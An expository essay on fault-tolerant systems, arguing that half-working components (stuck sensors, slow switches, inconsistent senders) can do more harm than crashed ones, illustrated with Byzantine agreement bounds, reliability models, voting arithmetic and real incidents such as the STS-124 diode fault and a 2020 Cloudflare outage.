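# Why degraded but still active components can be more dangerous than failed ones

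## What counts as degraded, silent and failed

Fault tolerance is the engineering of systems that keep working after some of their components go wrong. A component is any part whose output other parts use, such as a temperature sensor, a server, a robot in a group, or an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools). A component that half works can harm the rest of the system more than if it had stopped. This claim is easy to overstate, so it helps to start with a case small enough to work out by hand.

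A controller heats a room by averaging the readings of three thermometers and aiming for an average of 20 degrees. If one thermometer's battery dies, the controller averages the other two and keeps the room at 20. If that thermometer sticks at 50 instead, the average in a 20-degree room is (20 + 20 + 50) / 3 = 30, so the heating stays off. On a cold night, the room cools to 5 degrees before the average falls to 20 and the heating comes on, because (5 + 5 + 50) / 3 = 20.

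The result depends on the controller as much as on the thermometer. A controller that took the median, the middle one of the three readings, would get 20, so the reading of 50 would have no effect. A silent component is harmless only if the rest of the system treats its reading as missing. If a badly written controller recorded the missing reading from the thermometer with the flat battery as zero, it would heat the room to 30 degrees to bring the average up to 20.

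The claim is that a component can do more harm to the whole system when it degrades than when it falls silent. A degraded component still acts or responds, but slowly, wrongly or only in part. Testing the claim requires measuring the harm from both conditions for the same component in the same system. Comparing a slow disk in one data centre with a power cut in another does not test it, and neither does counting how many accidents began with a half-working part.

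### How often, how bad, how long

"More dangerous" combines three quantities: how often a fault occurs, how much harm it does per hour, and how many hours pass before somebody notices and ends it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out the field's standard vocabulary, covers all three. It defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable, and it gives outage length as one measure of severity.

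Multiplying how often a fault occurs, how much harm it does per hour and how long it lasts gives the expected harm per year. A fault can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose a shop's server crashes four times a year and loses 100 orders an hour while it is down, but an alarm brings a technician who fixes it within half an hour. The crashes lose 200 orders a year. Suppose the same server also turns slow once a year and loses 5 orders an hour for the six weeks it takes someone to work out why. The slowdown loses 5,040 orders, about twenty-five times as many as the crashes. It happens a quarter as often and loses one-twentieth as many orders per hour, but it lasts about 2,000 times as long.

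A similar distinction applies to ordinary outages, where reliability and availability have to be measured separately. Wismüller's *Distributed Systems* compares a system that fails for one millisecond every ten minutes with one that never fails but needs two weeks of service a year. The first is very unreliable but available practically all the time, while the second is reliable but available only 96% of the time.

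Fault-injection experiments mostly measure harm per hour, because researchers cause the fault deliberately and usually decide how long it lasts. Incident records often include durations, but they give frequencies only if someone also counted the components that stayed healthy, which doesn't happen often enough.

### Faults in order of how much they allow

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the incorrect part of a system's state, and a failure as the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. A corroded contact in the thermometer is a fault, and the 50 in its memory is an error. The thermometer fails when it sends out the 50. For the heating system, that failure is only a fault, and it would not spread further if the controller took the median of its readings. The system fails when it leaves the room at 5 degrees. Faults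 can also be dormant. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 does no damage while the room is at 20.

Researchers classify faults by the range of behavior they allow in the faulty component. Suppose the room also has an air conditioner whose own controller averages the readings from the same three thermometers.

| Class | What the component may do | The faulty thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stop, and send nothing more | The battery dies |
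| Omission | Skip some messages | Every third reading goes missing |
| Slowness (a timing fault) | Send correct values too late | The noon reading arrives at four o'clock |
| Wrong value, alike to all | Send the same false value to every user | Both controllers receive 50 |
| Byzantine fault | Anything, including different values to different members | The heating receives 5 and the air conditioner 50, so both run at once |

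Each of the first few classes is a special case of the next. Andreasson, in *Fault-Tolerant Systems*, treats a crash as an omission of every response, and an omission as a response that arrives infinitely late. *The consensus problem in fault-tolerant computing*, a survey by Barborak, Dahbura and Malek (1993), uses much the same ordering with more classes. It puts fail-stop below crash and adds an "authenticated" Byzantine class just below the top, in which a faulty member can send anything in its own name but cannot forge messages from others.

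Everything above a plain crash on this ladder is a kind of degraded component. The ladder ranks components by how freely they can misbehave, which does not determine how much harm they do. A Byzantine thermometer, for example, may happen to send 20 to everybody. The wider classes do reliably increase how much a designer has to prepare for, including how many components the system needs. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, describes the trade-off in terms of probability: if one assumption implies another, the more permissive one is at least as likely to be true. Assuming that components fail only by crashing is therefore riskier than assuming that they may do anything. Powell adds that the safer assumption does not automatically produce the more dependable system, since the extra components it requires can fail too.

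A few other terms overlap with the categories in the ladder. *Fail-slow* describes a component that still works, but well below its expected speed. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) applies the term to hardware and lists "limp mode" and "fail-stutter" as older names. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses *gray failure* for cases where some user of a system finds it broken while the system's own monitoring shows it as healthy. A slow disk that sets off an alarm is therefore fail-slow but not gray. A *silent error* is a wrong result that arrives without any error signal, and the term does not refer to a silent component.

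### How the other components find out

A fail-silent component delivers correct output or none. Fail-stop is stricter. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, specified that every other processor must also be able to detect the halt and read a protected part of the halted processor's storage to take over its work. The ability to detect the halt distinguishes fail-stop from fail-silent. For example, if a fail-silent thermometer sends a reading only when the temperature changes, the controller cannot tell whether the thermometer has failed or the temperature is steady.

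Avižienis and colleagues count a constant output as a kind of halt, so a thermometer stuck at 50 could belong to a fail-stop system by their definition. But by Schneider's definition the thermometer has not stopped, because its false value is visible to others. Schneider's definition is the useful one for comparing silent and degraded components.

According to Schneider, most real processors are not even good approximations of fail-stop processors. No processor built from a finite amount of hardware can be perfectly fail-stop, because some finite number of failures can disable all its error checks.

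In practice, the other components usually have to infer a stop from missing messages. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes the usual mechanism. Each process regularly sends every other process a message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is alive. If a receiver gets no heartbeat from process *q* within a set time, called the timeout, it adds *q* to a list of suspects. If a heartbeat from *q* arrives later, the suspicion was a mistake, so the receiver takes *q* off the list and lengthens its timeout for *q*.

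No timeout is right for every case. If messages and computing steps can take arbitrarily long, a crashed process and a very slow one look the same from outside. Sabel and Marzullo (1994) conclude in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* that nobody can implement true fail-stop in such a system. A short timeout expels components that are merely busy, while a long one keeps the others waiting for components that have crashed. Under the lengthening rule, receivers wait longer for a component that has been late a few times, so they also take longer to notice if it then crashes.

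Two processors may also disagree about whether a third has halted. Schneider points out that this can happen without synchronised clocks, and that it can be disastrous if the third is still running.

A heartbeat shows little more than that a component is running. The thermometer stuck at 50 can still send one every second. In a health check, a monitor goes further by sending the component a test request, or measuring some of its work, and comparing the result with what a healthy component would give. How much the check catches depends on what it examines. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, distinguishes checks that a server is running, checks of the server's own condition, and checks of its connections to the services it needs. The basic status checks don't cover the software inside the server or those connections.

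Even a check that measures the right thing can miss a fault if it averages the measurements. AWS's *Gray failures* gives the example of a service whose three customers see average delays of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, with an alarm that goes off when the overall average passes 60. If the first customer's delay rises to 70, the overall average is only 59.7 and the alarm doesn't go off, though that customer's service is now 40% slower, perhaps slow enough to trigger the customer's own timeouts. Averaging here hides the fault from the people who could repair it, whereas in the thermometer example it spread one component's fault to the whole system.

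### When a degraded component should do special harm

A reasonable hypothesis is that a degraded component does more harm than a silent one when other components depend on its output, they cannot tell that the output is faulty, and nothing removes the degraded component.

Avižienis and colleagues define dependence as the extent to which one system's dependability is affected by another's, anywhere from total to none. They define trust as accepted dependence, though the acceptance may be "unthinking", or even unwilling where there is no alternative. They suggest measuring trust by the extent to which a system makes no provision for the other's failures. By that measure, the averaging controller trusts each thermometer a good deal, while a controller that takes the median hardly trusts any single one.

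Sometimes a fault makes a system depend more on the faulty component. In *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus 6*, Cui describes load balancers, which distribute incoming requests over a group of servers, that send each new request to the server with the fewest open requests. A broken server that instantly rejects every request always has few open, so it can receive more traffic than the healthy servers. If a server accepted requests but never answered them, its open requests would soon build up and the load balancer would send new ones elsewhere.

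Cloud operators have vast resources for replacing broken parts, but Li and Huang (2024) note in *Gray Failure* that these are useful only if somebody or something can detect the failure. A crash tends to trigger a replacement, but a half-working part may not.

People can know about a fault and still not remove it. AWS lists "do nothing and wait" among the ordinary responses to a gray failure and reports that many customers are content with it for most of their workloads, because the alternatives take money and effort. That may well be sensible, but it means better detection alone may not shorten the harm.

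Dependence mostly sets the harm per hour, while detection and removal set the duration. None of the three has much to do with how often components degrade. If the hypothesis is right, removing any one condition, for instance by labelling the bad readings as bad, should shrink or close the gap in harm between degraded and silent components. Systems in which all three conditions hold and the silent component still does more harm would count against it.

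### Where silence is worse

A weakened component is better than a stopped one when the system has no spare, but it can be worse when there is a spare that starts only if a component stops. Suppose four pumps, each moving 100 litres a minute, keep a mine dry against an inflow of 400 litres a minute. If one pump weakens to 60, water gathers at 40 litres a minute, and switching that pump off would raise the rate to 100. If the mine also has a fifth pump that starts only when another one stops, switching off the weak pump keeps the mine dry, while leaving it running still lets in 40 litres a minute more than the pumps remove.

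Schneider sets the same condition for fail-stop processors. The others can take over a halted processor's work only if they have enough capacity left to finish everything on time. Removing a bad component can even spread the problem. Huang and colleagues describe a case from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which removing a failing storage server forced the system to copy that server's data onto the remaining servers, and the strain put more of them in the same state.

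The claim also fails where silence already has a meaning. A smoke detector is quiet when there is no fire, so during a fire a dead one in effect sends a wrong value, "no fire". A detector that goes off every time somebody makes toast is a nuisance, but it may still wake people when there is a fire. For a component like this, a crash is more serious than its place in the ranking suggests. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, such as a blinking light, which lets people tell a working detector from a dead one when both are silent.

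Some components cannot safely go silent. At motorway speed, steering that stops responding is even more dangerous than steering that responds late, unless a second system can take over immediately.

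## Proofs about agreement when some members send wrong messages

Taking the median protects a controller from one wild reading, but it doesn't make two controllers agree. Suppose the two healthy thermometers read 19 and 21, and the faulty one sends 5 to the heating and 50 to the air conditioner. The heating takes the median of 5, 19 and 21, which is 19, and switches on. The air conditioner takes the median of 19, 21 and 50, which is 21, and switches on too. If the third thermometer had a flat battery and sent nothing, both controllers would take the midpoint of 19 and 21, which is 20, and stay off.

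The obvious fix is to let the controllers compare what they received. Whether this works depends on how many members the group has and what the faulty ones can do, and computer scientists have proved the exact limits.

### Three generals and four

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, posed the question as a story. Generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat". Some of the generals may be traitors, perhaps including the commander. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

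1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies an input, such as a sensor, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. Every message sent arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. A traitor can put anything in his own messages, including false reports of what others told him.

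No procedure works with three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 tells him, "The commander told me to retreat." If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, condition 2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But the commander could instead be a traitor who sent the lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 could be reporting his honestly. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. In the second case, Lieutenant 2 received "retreat" and hears that Lieutenant 1 was told to attack, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which violates condition 1.

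Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by the same three people (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), gives the rigorous proof. Lamport recalls that before it appeared, people generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

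A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant forwards what he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander ordered an attack, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two copies of "attack" and one value from Lieutenant 3, so they attack. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and forward his orders faithfully. They therefore hold the same three values and make the same decision, though the commander's orders determine what it is.

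Three generals who cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor can do so when that one may instead die at any moment but never sends a false message. If the commander dies after sending "attack" to Lieutenant 1 only, Lieutenant 1 forwards the order, Lieutenant 2 can believe it, and both attack. If the commander dies before sending any order, both lieutenants find that neither has one, and they retreat by default. If a lieutenant dies, the other obeys the commander.

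To handle *m* traitors, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 generals. If six generals could handle two traitors, then three could handle one, by each acting out the parts of two of the six. Three generals can't handle one traitor, so six can't handle two. Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if the loyal ones only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. The number of messages their procedure takes also grows quickly, from 9 for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors.

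### What each kind of fault costs

In many practical systems, a decision stands once a quorum, meaning a large enough set of members, has confirmed it. If a group of *N* members has to keep working when *f* of them don't answer, it can't wait for more than *N* − *f* confirmations. Any two quorums of that size have at least 2(*N* − *f*) − *N* = *N* − 2*f* members in common.

If faulty members only crash, one shared member is enough, because it holds a true record of the earlier decision. *N* − 2*f* must then be at least 1, so *N* must be at least 2*f* + 1. If faulty members can send anything, the overlap must contain a healthy member even when all *f* faulty ones are in it. *N* − 2*f* must then be at least *f* + 1, so *N* must be at least 3*f* + 1. *How to Tolerate Half Less One Byzantine Nodes in Practical Distributed Systems*, by Correia, Neves and Veríssimo, gives the same limit for practical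 systems that keep copies of a service on several machines to survive intrusions.

With one faulty member in a group of four, any two quorums of three share at least two members, at least one of them healthy. In a group of three, two quorums of two may share only the faulty member. Suppose computers A, B and C store the target temperature for a house, and C is faulty. One resident sets the target to 21, and A and C confirm it. Another sets it to 16, and B and C confirm that. Both residents believe they have succeeded, but A and B now hold different targets. If C had crashed, each change would have needed confirmation from both A and B, which would have exposed the conflict. Requiring all three to confirm would also expose it, but then C could block every change by not answering.

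Signatures that nobody can forge make the generals' problem much easier. A traitorous commander who signs one order to attack and another to retreat is exposed as soon as the lieutenants exchange letters. Both lieutenants then have the same two orders and can use the same rule to choose between them. Three generals are therefore enough to handle one traitor, and the signed procedure works with any number of traitors in a group of any size. In his summary of the 1980 paper, Lamport writes that 2*f* + 1 processors are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones when messages are signed. Passing on a single order takes fewer processors, but a group that votes on its results still needs a majority of its members to be working correctly.

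The lieutenants also need to know how long to wait for each other's letters. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive within a maximum delay and that clocks agree to within a fixed error. Without a limit on delay, A can't tell whether B has crashed or is slow, so each must be ready to act without the other. C can then send one resident a signed confirmation of 21 and the other a signed confirmation of 16 before anybody compares the two. This is why systems that can't rely on timing need 3*f* + 1 members even with signatures.

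Lamport and colleagues report that without synchronised clocks, or some equivalent assumption, agreement can be impossible even if the traitors only fail to send messages. Silence is easier to tolerate than wrong messages only if the other members can recognise it, as they can with fail-stop components.

Real groups can suffer several kinds of fault at once. Thambidurai and Park proposed a single bound for mixtures in 1988:

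*N* > 2*a* + 2*s* + *b* + *r*

Here *a* is the number of members that may send different wrong values to different receivers, *s* is the number that send the same wrong value to everyone, and *b* is the number whose output is missing or obviously corrupt. The last term, *r*, is the number of rounds in which members forward what they received, and it must be at least *a*. For a single fault, the bound works out as follows.

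| The one faulty member sends | Forwarding rounds | Bound | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wrong values to different receivers | 1 | *N* > 2 + 1 | 4 |
| The same wrong value to everyone | 0 | *N* > 2 | 3 |
| Nothing, or obvious garbage | 0 | *N* > 1 | 2 |

A wrong value counts twice because a correct value has to cancel it out in the vote, while a missing value counts once because the members leave it out. Each forwarding round requires one more member, since a member takes no part when the others check its value. Compared with the thermometer with the flat battery, a group therefore needs one more member to tolerate the thermometer stuck at 50 and two more to tolerate the one that sends 5 and 50.

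The bound is right, but the procedure that came with it was wrong. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, found the mistake while trying to verify the procedure with a mechanical proof checker. The procedure can fail with five members, which satisfies the bound, when the sender sends nothing and one receiver is inconsistent. The three healthy receivers each record an error and forward "error" to the others. Under the procedure, they leave errors out of the vote, so the only value left is the one from the inconsistent receiver, which can send each of them a different value. The healthy receivers can therefore disagree, even though the silent sender would have done no harm by itself.

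Lincoln and Rushby's correction distinguishes "I received nothing from you" from "you report that the sender sent nothing", and counts the second as a vote. They admit they wrote convincing proofs of several repairs that turned out to be wrong. With the corrected procedure and one forwarding round, a group of six can survive five silent members, but only two that send the same wrong value to everyone. If one member sends different values to different members, the group can also survive either one consistently wrong member or two silent ones.

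However, the silence has to look the same to every receiver. If a member crashes partway through sending and only some receivers get its value, this scheme classes the fault as inconsistent, the kind that takes the most redundancy to tolerate.

### One stuck member in a group that averages

Instead of voting, the members of some groups repeatedly adjust their values towards one another, as sensors might when settling on a common estimate. Suppose ten healthy members hold the value 20 and an eleventh is stuck at 30. In every round, each healthy member replaces its value with the average of all eleven.

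After one round, the healthy members hold (10 × 20 + 30) / 11, or about 20.9. Their distance from 30 shrinks to ten-elevenths of its previous size each time, so after *k* rounds they hold

30 − 10 × (10/11)^*k*

Suppose ten members start with the correct value of 20, an eleventh always sends 30, and each of the ten takes the average of all eleven values every round. The ten members' value rises to 25.3 after eight rounds and 29.1 after twenty-five, and it keeps approaching 30. If the eleventh member is silent instead, the others average ten values of 20 and stay at 20.

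Adding healthy members delays this but doesn't prevent it. With a thousand healthy members instead of ten, the group takes 2,304 rounds instead of 25 to come within one degree of the stuck value. If the eleven members averaged their values only once, as the controller does in the thermometer example, the error would be limited to 0.9 degrees. Repeated averaging makes the error grow because the stuck member pulls the others toward its value in every round, while its own value never changes.

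A simple rule prevents the drift. Each member discards the *F* highest and the *F* lowest values and averages the rest, where *F* is the largest number of faulty members the group has to tolerate. With *F* = 1, the members discard the 30 and one of the 20s, and stay at 20. The rule also works when the healthy members' values differ, because every remaining value lies within the range of the healthy ones. If a faulty value remains, the members have discarded *F* values at least as high. At most *F* − 1 of those can be faulty, so at least one is healthy. The same argument applies at the low end.

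If all members hear one another, *N* must again be greater than 3*F*, as in the generals' problem, so a group of eleven can tolerate three faulty members. If each member hears only its neighbours, the layout of the network matters too. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule so that each member discards up to *F* of the answers it rates worst. The paper's condition is that, for any two separate subgroups, at least one contains a member with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its subgroup. Otherwise, discarding *F* messages per member could cut both subgroups off from outside answers, and they could settle on different ones.

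The rule discards true outliers along with false ones. If a fire starts next to one of the eleven thermometers, the rule will discard the only reading that shows it.

### Broken parts have no motives

These proofs assume the worst possible behavior, in which a traitor sends each recipient the false message that will do the most damage. An engineer might object that this makes them a poor guide to machinery. A cracked component doesn't choose its errors, so perhaps the fourth computer protects only against something an enemy would do.

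The malice, though, comes mostly from the story. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport explains that he chose generals because he had learned from a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers that a story attracts attention. Lincoln and Rushby dropped the word "malicious" from their fault classes because they found it unhelpful. The proof for three generals needs only two errors to be possible: a commander's order may reach one lieutenant as "attack" and the other as "retreat", or a lieutenant may misreport the order he received. Neither error requires malice. A processor can cause the second by garbling a message it forwards. Lamport and colleagues point out that a weak voltage can cause the first, when a faulty unit puts a signal halfway between 0 and 1 on a shared wire and some processors read it as a 0 while others read it as a 1.

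Malice does affect how strong signatures must be. Against random malfunctions, a signature can be as simple as multiplication by a secret number, and with 32-bit values a broken processor has about one chance in four billion of producing a valid one by accident. An intelligent attacker could work out the secret, so protection against attackers requires real cryptography. The objection therefore has some merit when choosing a signature scheme, but much less when deciding whether faulty members can send inconsistent values.

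In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) illustrated Byzantine faults with real hardware failures because they thought many designers of dependable systems still misunderstood the problem. They define a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers, regardless of intent. Their cases include a series of incidents in the digital controls of a fly-by-wire airliner that nearly caused the whole type to be grounded.

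In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll traces a later case to a single part. On 13 May 2008, while crews were loading fuel into a space shuttle for mission STS-124, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other. All four computers were healthy. The fault was a cracked diode in a box that sent data to all four over a shared line. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, so the electrical pulses in each message built up gradually instead of starting at full strength. Small differences in each computer's receiver and wiring determined whether it registered the first few bits.

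If the box had failed completely, all four computers would have lost the same data at the same moment. Because it was still partly working, the computers voted out a healthy member. Driscoll regards voting out members as inherently dangerous, since one inconsistent part can lead healthy members to vote each other out one at a time. He also describes an earlier laboratory case in which a technician fitted the wrong resistor to a shuttle data line, which split four computers into two disagreeing pairs. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes a June 2020 aircraft incident to the same problem. All three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway.

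These cases show that broken parts can behave this way. A well-known example from data centres is weaker evidence of that, but better evidence for the broader claim that half-working components can be more dangerous than failed ones. On 2 November 2020, customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had trouble with its control systems for six hours and 33 minutes. At times a quarter of the requests from customers' software failed, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* traces this to a network switch that partly failed for six minutes.

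The switch was one of a pair, and either could carry the full load. It dropped some of the servers' traffic but kept up enough routine signalling for them to treat it as working. According to Lianza and Snook, a complete failure would have moved all the traffic to the other switch. The partial failure instead cut off one member of a three-member cluster from the leader but not from the third member. The cut-off member kept calling elections and voting for itself, while the third member kept voting for the old leader. The ties stopped the cluster from recording anything new. If the cut-off member had crashed, the other two would have carried on under the same leader.

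Two database clusters relied on this cluster to register that their main copies were healthy. When they couldn't register, software automatically promoted backup copies. A defect then forced a rebuild of all the remaining copies, which took hours for the database that handled logins. Most of the six and a half hours therefore came from that defect, which a clean crash of the main database would also have exposed. If Lianza and Snook are right about the switchover, a clean crash of the switch would not have exposed it, but that is the engineers' judgement of their own design, not a test result.

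The outage was probably an omission fault rather than a Byzantine one, since messages went missing but no member sent false ones. Lianza and Snook added a postscript accepting this view from other specialists. Three members are enough to survive one omission fault, and here two of the three could still reach each other. The weak point was the election rule, which let a member with a bad connection keep interrupting a working majority. In a known fix, a member holds a trial vote before calling an election, and the others refuse if they have recently heard from a leader. A leader that can't reach a majority must also step down, because otherwise the trial vote can keep a useless leader in place.

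### How often the worst case happens

The bounds cover the worst thing a faulty member could do, regardless of how often it happens. A group needs its fourth computer to guarantee agreement whether inconsistent faults occur weekly or never. The proofs also don't measure the harm a disagreement causes, so two controllers that differ by a degree count as a failure just as much as two that steer an aircraft in opposite directions.

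Slowness matters for much of the claim about degraded components, but these proofs consider it only as lateness. In the procedures with deadlines, a message that arrives too late counts as missing, so a member that is late for everybody is no harder to tolerate than a dead one. A member that is late for only some of the others is harder to tolerate, and Lincoln and Rushby put it in the same class as one that sends inconsistent values. The proofs don't cover the harm that a slow component does to systems that set no deadline and keep waiting for it.

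The proofs also assume that nobody can judge a message by its content. A lieutenant who can't see the city, for example, finds "attack" and "retreat" equally plausible. When members can check a claim for themselves, a group may do better than the bound suggests. Examples include some robot swarms that tolerate lying robots, and the teams of AI agents in Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, which exceeded the one-third limit.

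Specialists disagree about whether to add the extra members. Lamport and colleagues argue that a system needing extremely high reliability can't assume its computers will never answer incorrectly, and so has to accept the full expense. Lianza and Snook reply that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to build correctly. Lincoln and Rushby's admission that they produced wrong proofs gives that view some support. They also note that, in a design that treats every fault as Byzantine, going from four computers to five or six adds parts that can break but doesn't let the group survive a second fault.

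The disagreement is largely about how often inconsistent faults occur, which designers can't judge well from experience. Driscoll estimates that a designer twenty years into a career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. Safety-critical systems usually have to keep the chance of failure in any hour below one in ten million, and sometimes below one in a billion. A designer who has never seen an inconsistent fault therefore has very little evidence about whether such faults are rare enough to meet those limits.

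## Reliability models of redundancy

The agreement proofs show how many faulty members a group can survive, however unlikely the faults are. Reliability models start from the probability of each fault. Their simplest result is the usual argument for redundancy. If each of *N* parts fails with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability *p*^*N*. Suppose a mine has three pumps, any one of which can keep it dry, and each breaks down one day in ten. All three are out of action on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of days, or one day in a thousand.

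The argument has three premises:

1. The parts fail independently of one another.
2. A failed part is silent. It stops contributing and does nothing else.
3. One working part is enough.

Real pumps can violate all of these premises. The three pumps may share a power cable, a broken pump may let water run back down its pipe, and the mine may need two pumps at once after heavy rain. The premise of silence matters most here because degraded components violate it by definition.

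### When one partial fault defeats the whole

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, gave each part three possible states instead of two. A part works, has a harmful partial fault (probability *p*₁), or has failed completely (probability *p*₆). The system works if no part has the partial fault and at least one part works.

The chance that no part has the partial fault is (1 − *p*₁)^*N*. That includes the case in which every part has failed completely, so its probability has to come off:

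*R* = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*

Winfield and Nembrini tried *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, so that complete failures are a hundred times as common as partial ones.

| Parts | Every part has failed completely | At least one part has the partial fault | Reliability *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.899 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.9959 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 4.9% | 0.951 |

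Adding a third part to a group of two lowers the risk from complete failures by 0.9 percentage points and raises the risk from partial failures by 0.1. A fourth part lowers the first risk by only 0.09 points and still raises the second by 0.1, so a group of three is the most reliable. A group of 107 or more is less reliable than a single part.

The mix of failures changes even faster than the total. Partial faults cause 1% of system failures with one part, 75% with three, and nearly all with five, even though they remain just as rare in each part. Huang and colleagues report that major breakdowns in cloud systems tend to come from gray failures. The model predicts the same for any system with many spares, even if its parts seldom degrade. If half-working parts dominate a list of incidents, the main reason may therefore be that the operator has dealt with crashes.

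The model can't show that partial faults are dangerous, because it assumes that one of them defeats the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini had in mind a robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked, and they note that a group can sometimes pull free of such a robot. If only one partial fault in ten were harmful, the best number of parts would rise to four and *R* to 0.9995. They also criticise the usual formula for assuming that one working part is enough, yet their formula keeps that assumption. They attach a "health warning" to the result, which seems right. The useful part is the shape of the reliability curve, which rises and then falls as parts are added whenever partial faults are possible but rarer than complete ones.

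By the 1950s, engineers had met the same trade-off in relays, which are electrically operated switches. If several relays are wired side by side, current flows when any of them closes. A relay that sticks open then has no effect, because the others can still carry the current, but one that sticks closed defeats the circuit, because the others cannot switch the current off. If *p*₁ is the chance that a relay sticks closed and *p*₆ is the chance that it sticks open, the reliability is again (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*. Which fault is dangerous depends on the wiring as much as on the relay. If the same relays are wired end to end, one stuck open blocks the current for good, while one stuck closed is harmless as long as another can open.

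### Wrong votes and missing votes

Voting lets a redundant system survive some wrong answers, but the system loses much of the benefit predicted by *p*^*N*. Suppose three voters independently answer a yes-or-no question, each correctly 80% of the time. If they abstain whenever they would have been wrong, the group lacks a right answer only when all three abstain, or 0.8% of the time. If they vote wrongly instead, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, thirteen times as often.

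When all three voters are healthy, each is right 80% of the time and the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one stops voting and a coin toss settles ties, the group is right 80% of the time, no better than a single healthy voter. If that voter instead keeps voting but is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 76.8% of the time.

The difference is small because the third vote matters only when the other two split, which happens 32% of the time. In those cases the third voter replaces a coin toss, which is right half the time. A voter whose accuracy has declined from 80% to 60% is therefore still worth keeping, since the group then reaches 83.2%. In this model, a degraded voter does more harm than a silent one only if its accuracy has fallen below 50%.

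That holds if the voters' errors are independent. The third voter's effect depends on how often it is right when the other two disagree. For example, two voters who are each right 80% of the time may disagree on 32 of every 100 questions. A third voter who is right on 12 of those and on all 68 others is also right 80% of the time, but the group is right only 76% of the time and would do better if the third voter abstained.

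A majority vote can be less reliable than its best voter, even when every voter is right more than half the time. If one voter is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Ignoring the two weaker voters would raise that to 90%. Each of them would need to be right at least 75% of the time for the vote to match the strong voter alone.

The harm here comes from the rule that gives every voter the same weight. A group that knew each voter's record could weight the votes accordingly, and would ignore the two weaker voters. It could even gain accuracy from a voter known to be right only 40% of the time, by reversing that voter's answers. So the harm depends on the group not knowing how bad the voter is, one of the conditions proposed earlier for a degraded component to be especially harmful.

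### One request through many switches

More voters dilute a bad vote. In a system that waits for everybody, more members make it likelier that one of them is slow.

Loading a page from a large website can require answers from many servers, and each answer travels through a network switch. If a switch fails completely, the network routes traffic around it. According to Huang and colleagues, networks typically don't route around a switch that drops only some of its packets at random. The sender must then retransmit the lost packets, so the answer arrives late.

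Suppose each switch has a 1% chance of being degraded in this way, and a page has to wait for answers through *n* different switches. The chance of a delay is 1 − 0.99^*n*. A page is late 1% of the time if it depends on one switch, 3.9% if it depends on four, and 63% if it depends on a hundred. If the same switches had failed completely and the network had routed around them with capacity to spare, no page would be late once the traffic had moved.

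In a real data centre many messages share a few switches. If a page needs *m* messages and each takes one of *n* switches at random, the chance that at least one message uses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With ten switches, this chance is 10% for one message, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. StorageMojo, a blog about data storage, describes a case with ten core switches and a thousand servers, in which a single degraded switch delays nearly every request. Adding switches then makes things worse, because it raises the chance that at least one of them is degraded.

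Most of the damage comes from having to wait for every answer, although Huang and colleagues present the effect as redundancy lowering availability. A page that needs a single message has a 1% chance of encountering a degraded switch whether the network has ten switches or a hundred. If a page that depends on a hundred switches could do without the five slowest answers, its chance of a delay would fall from 63% to about 0.05%.

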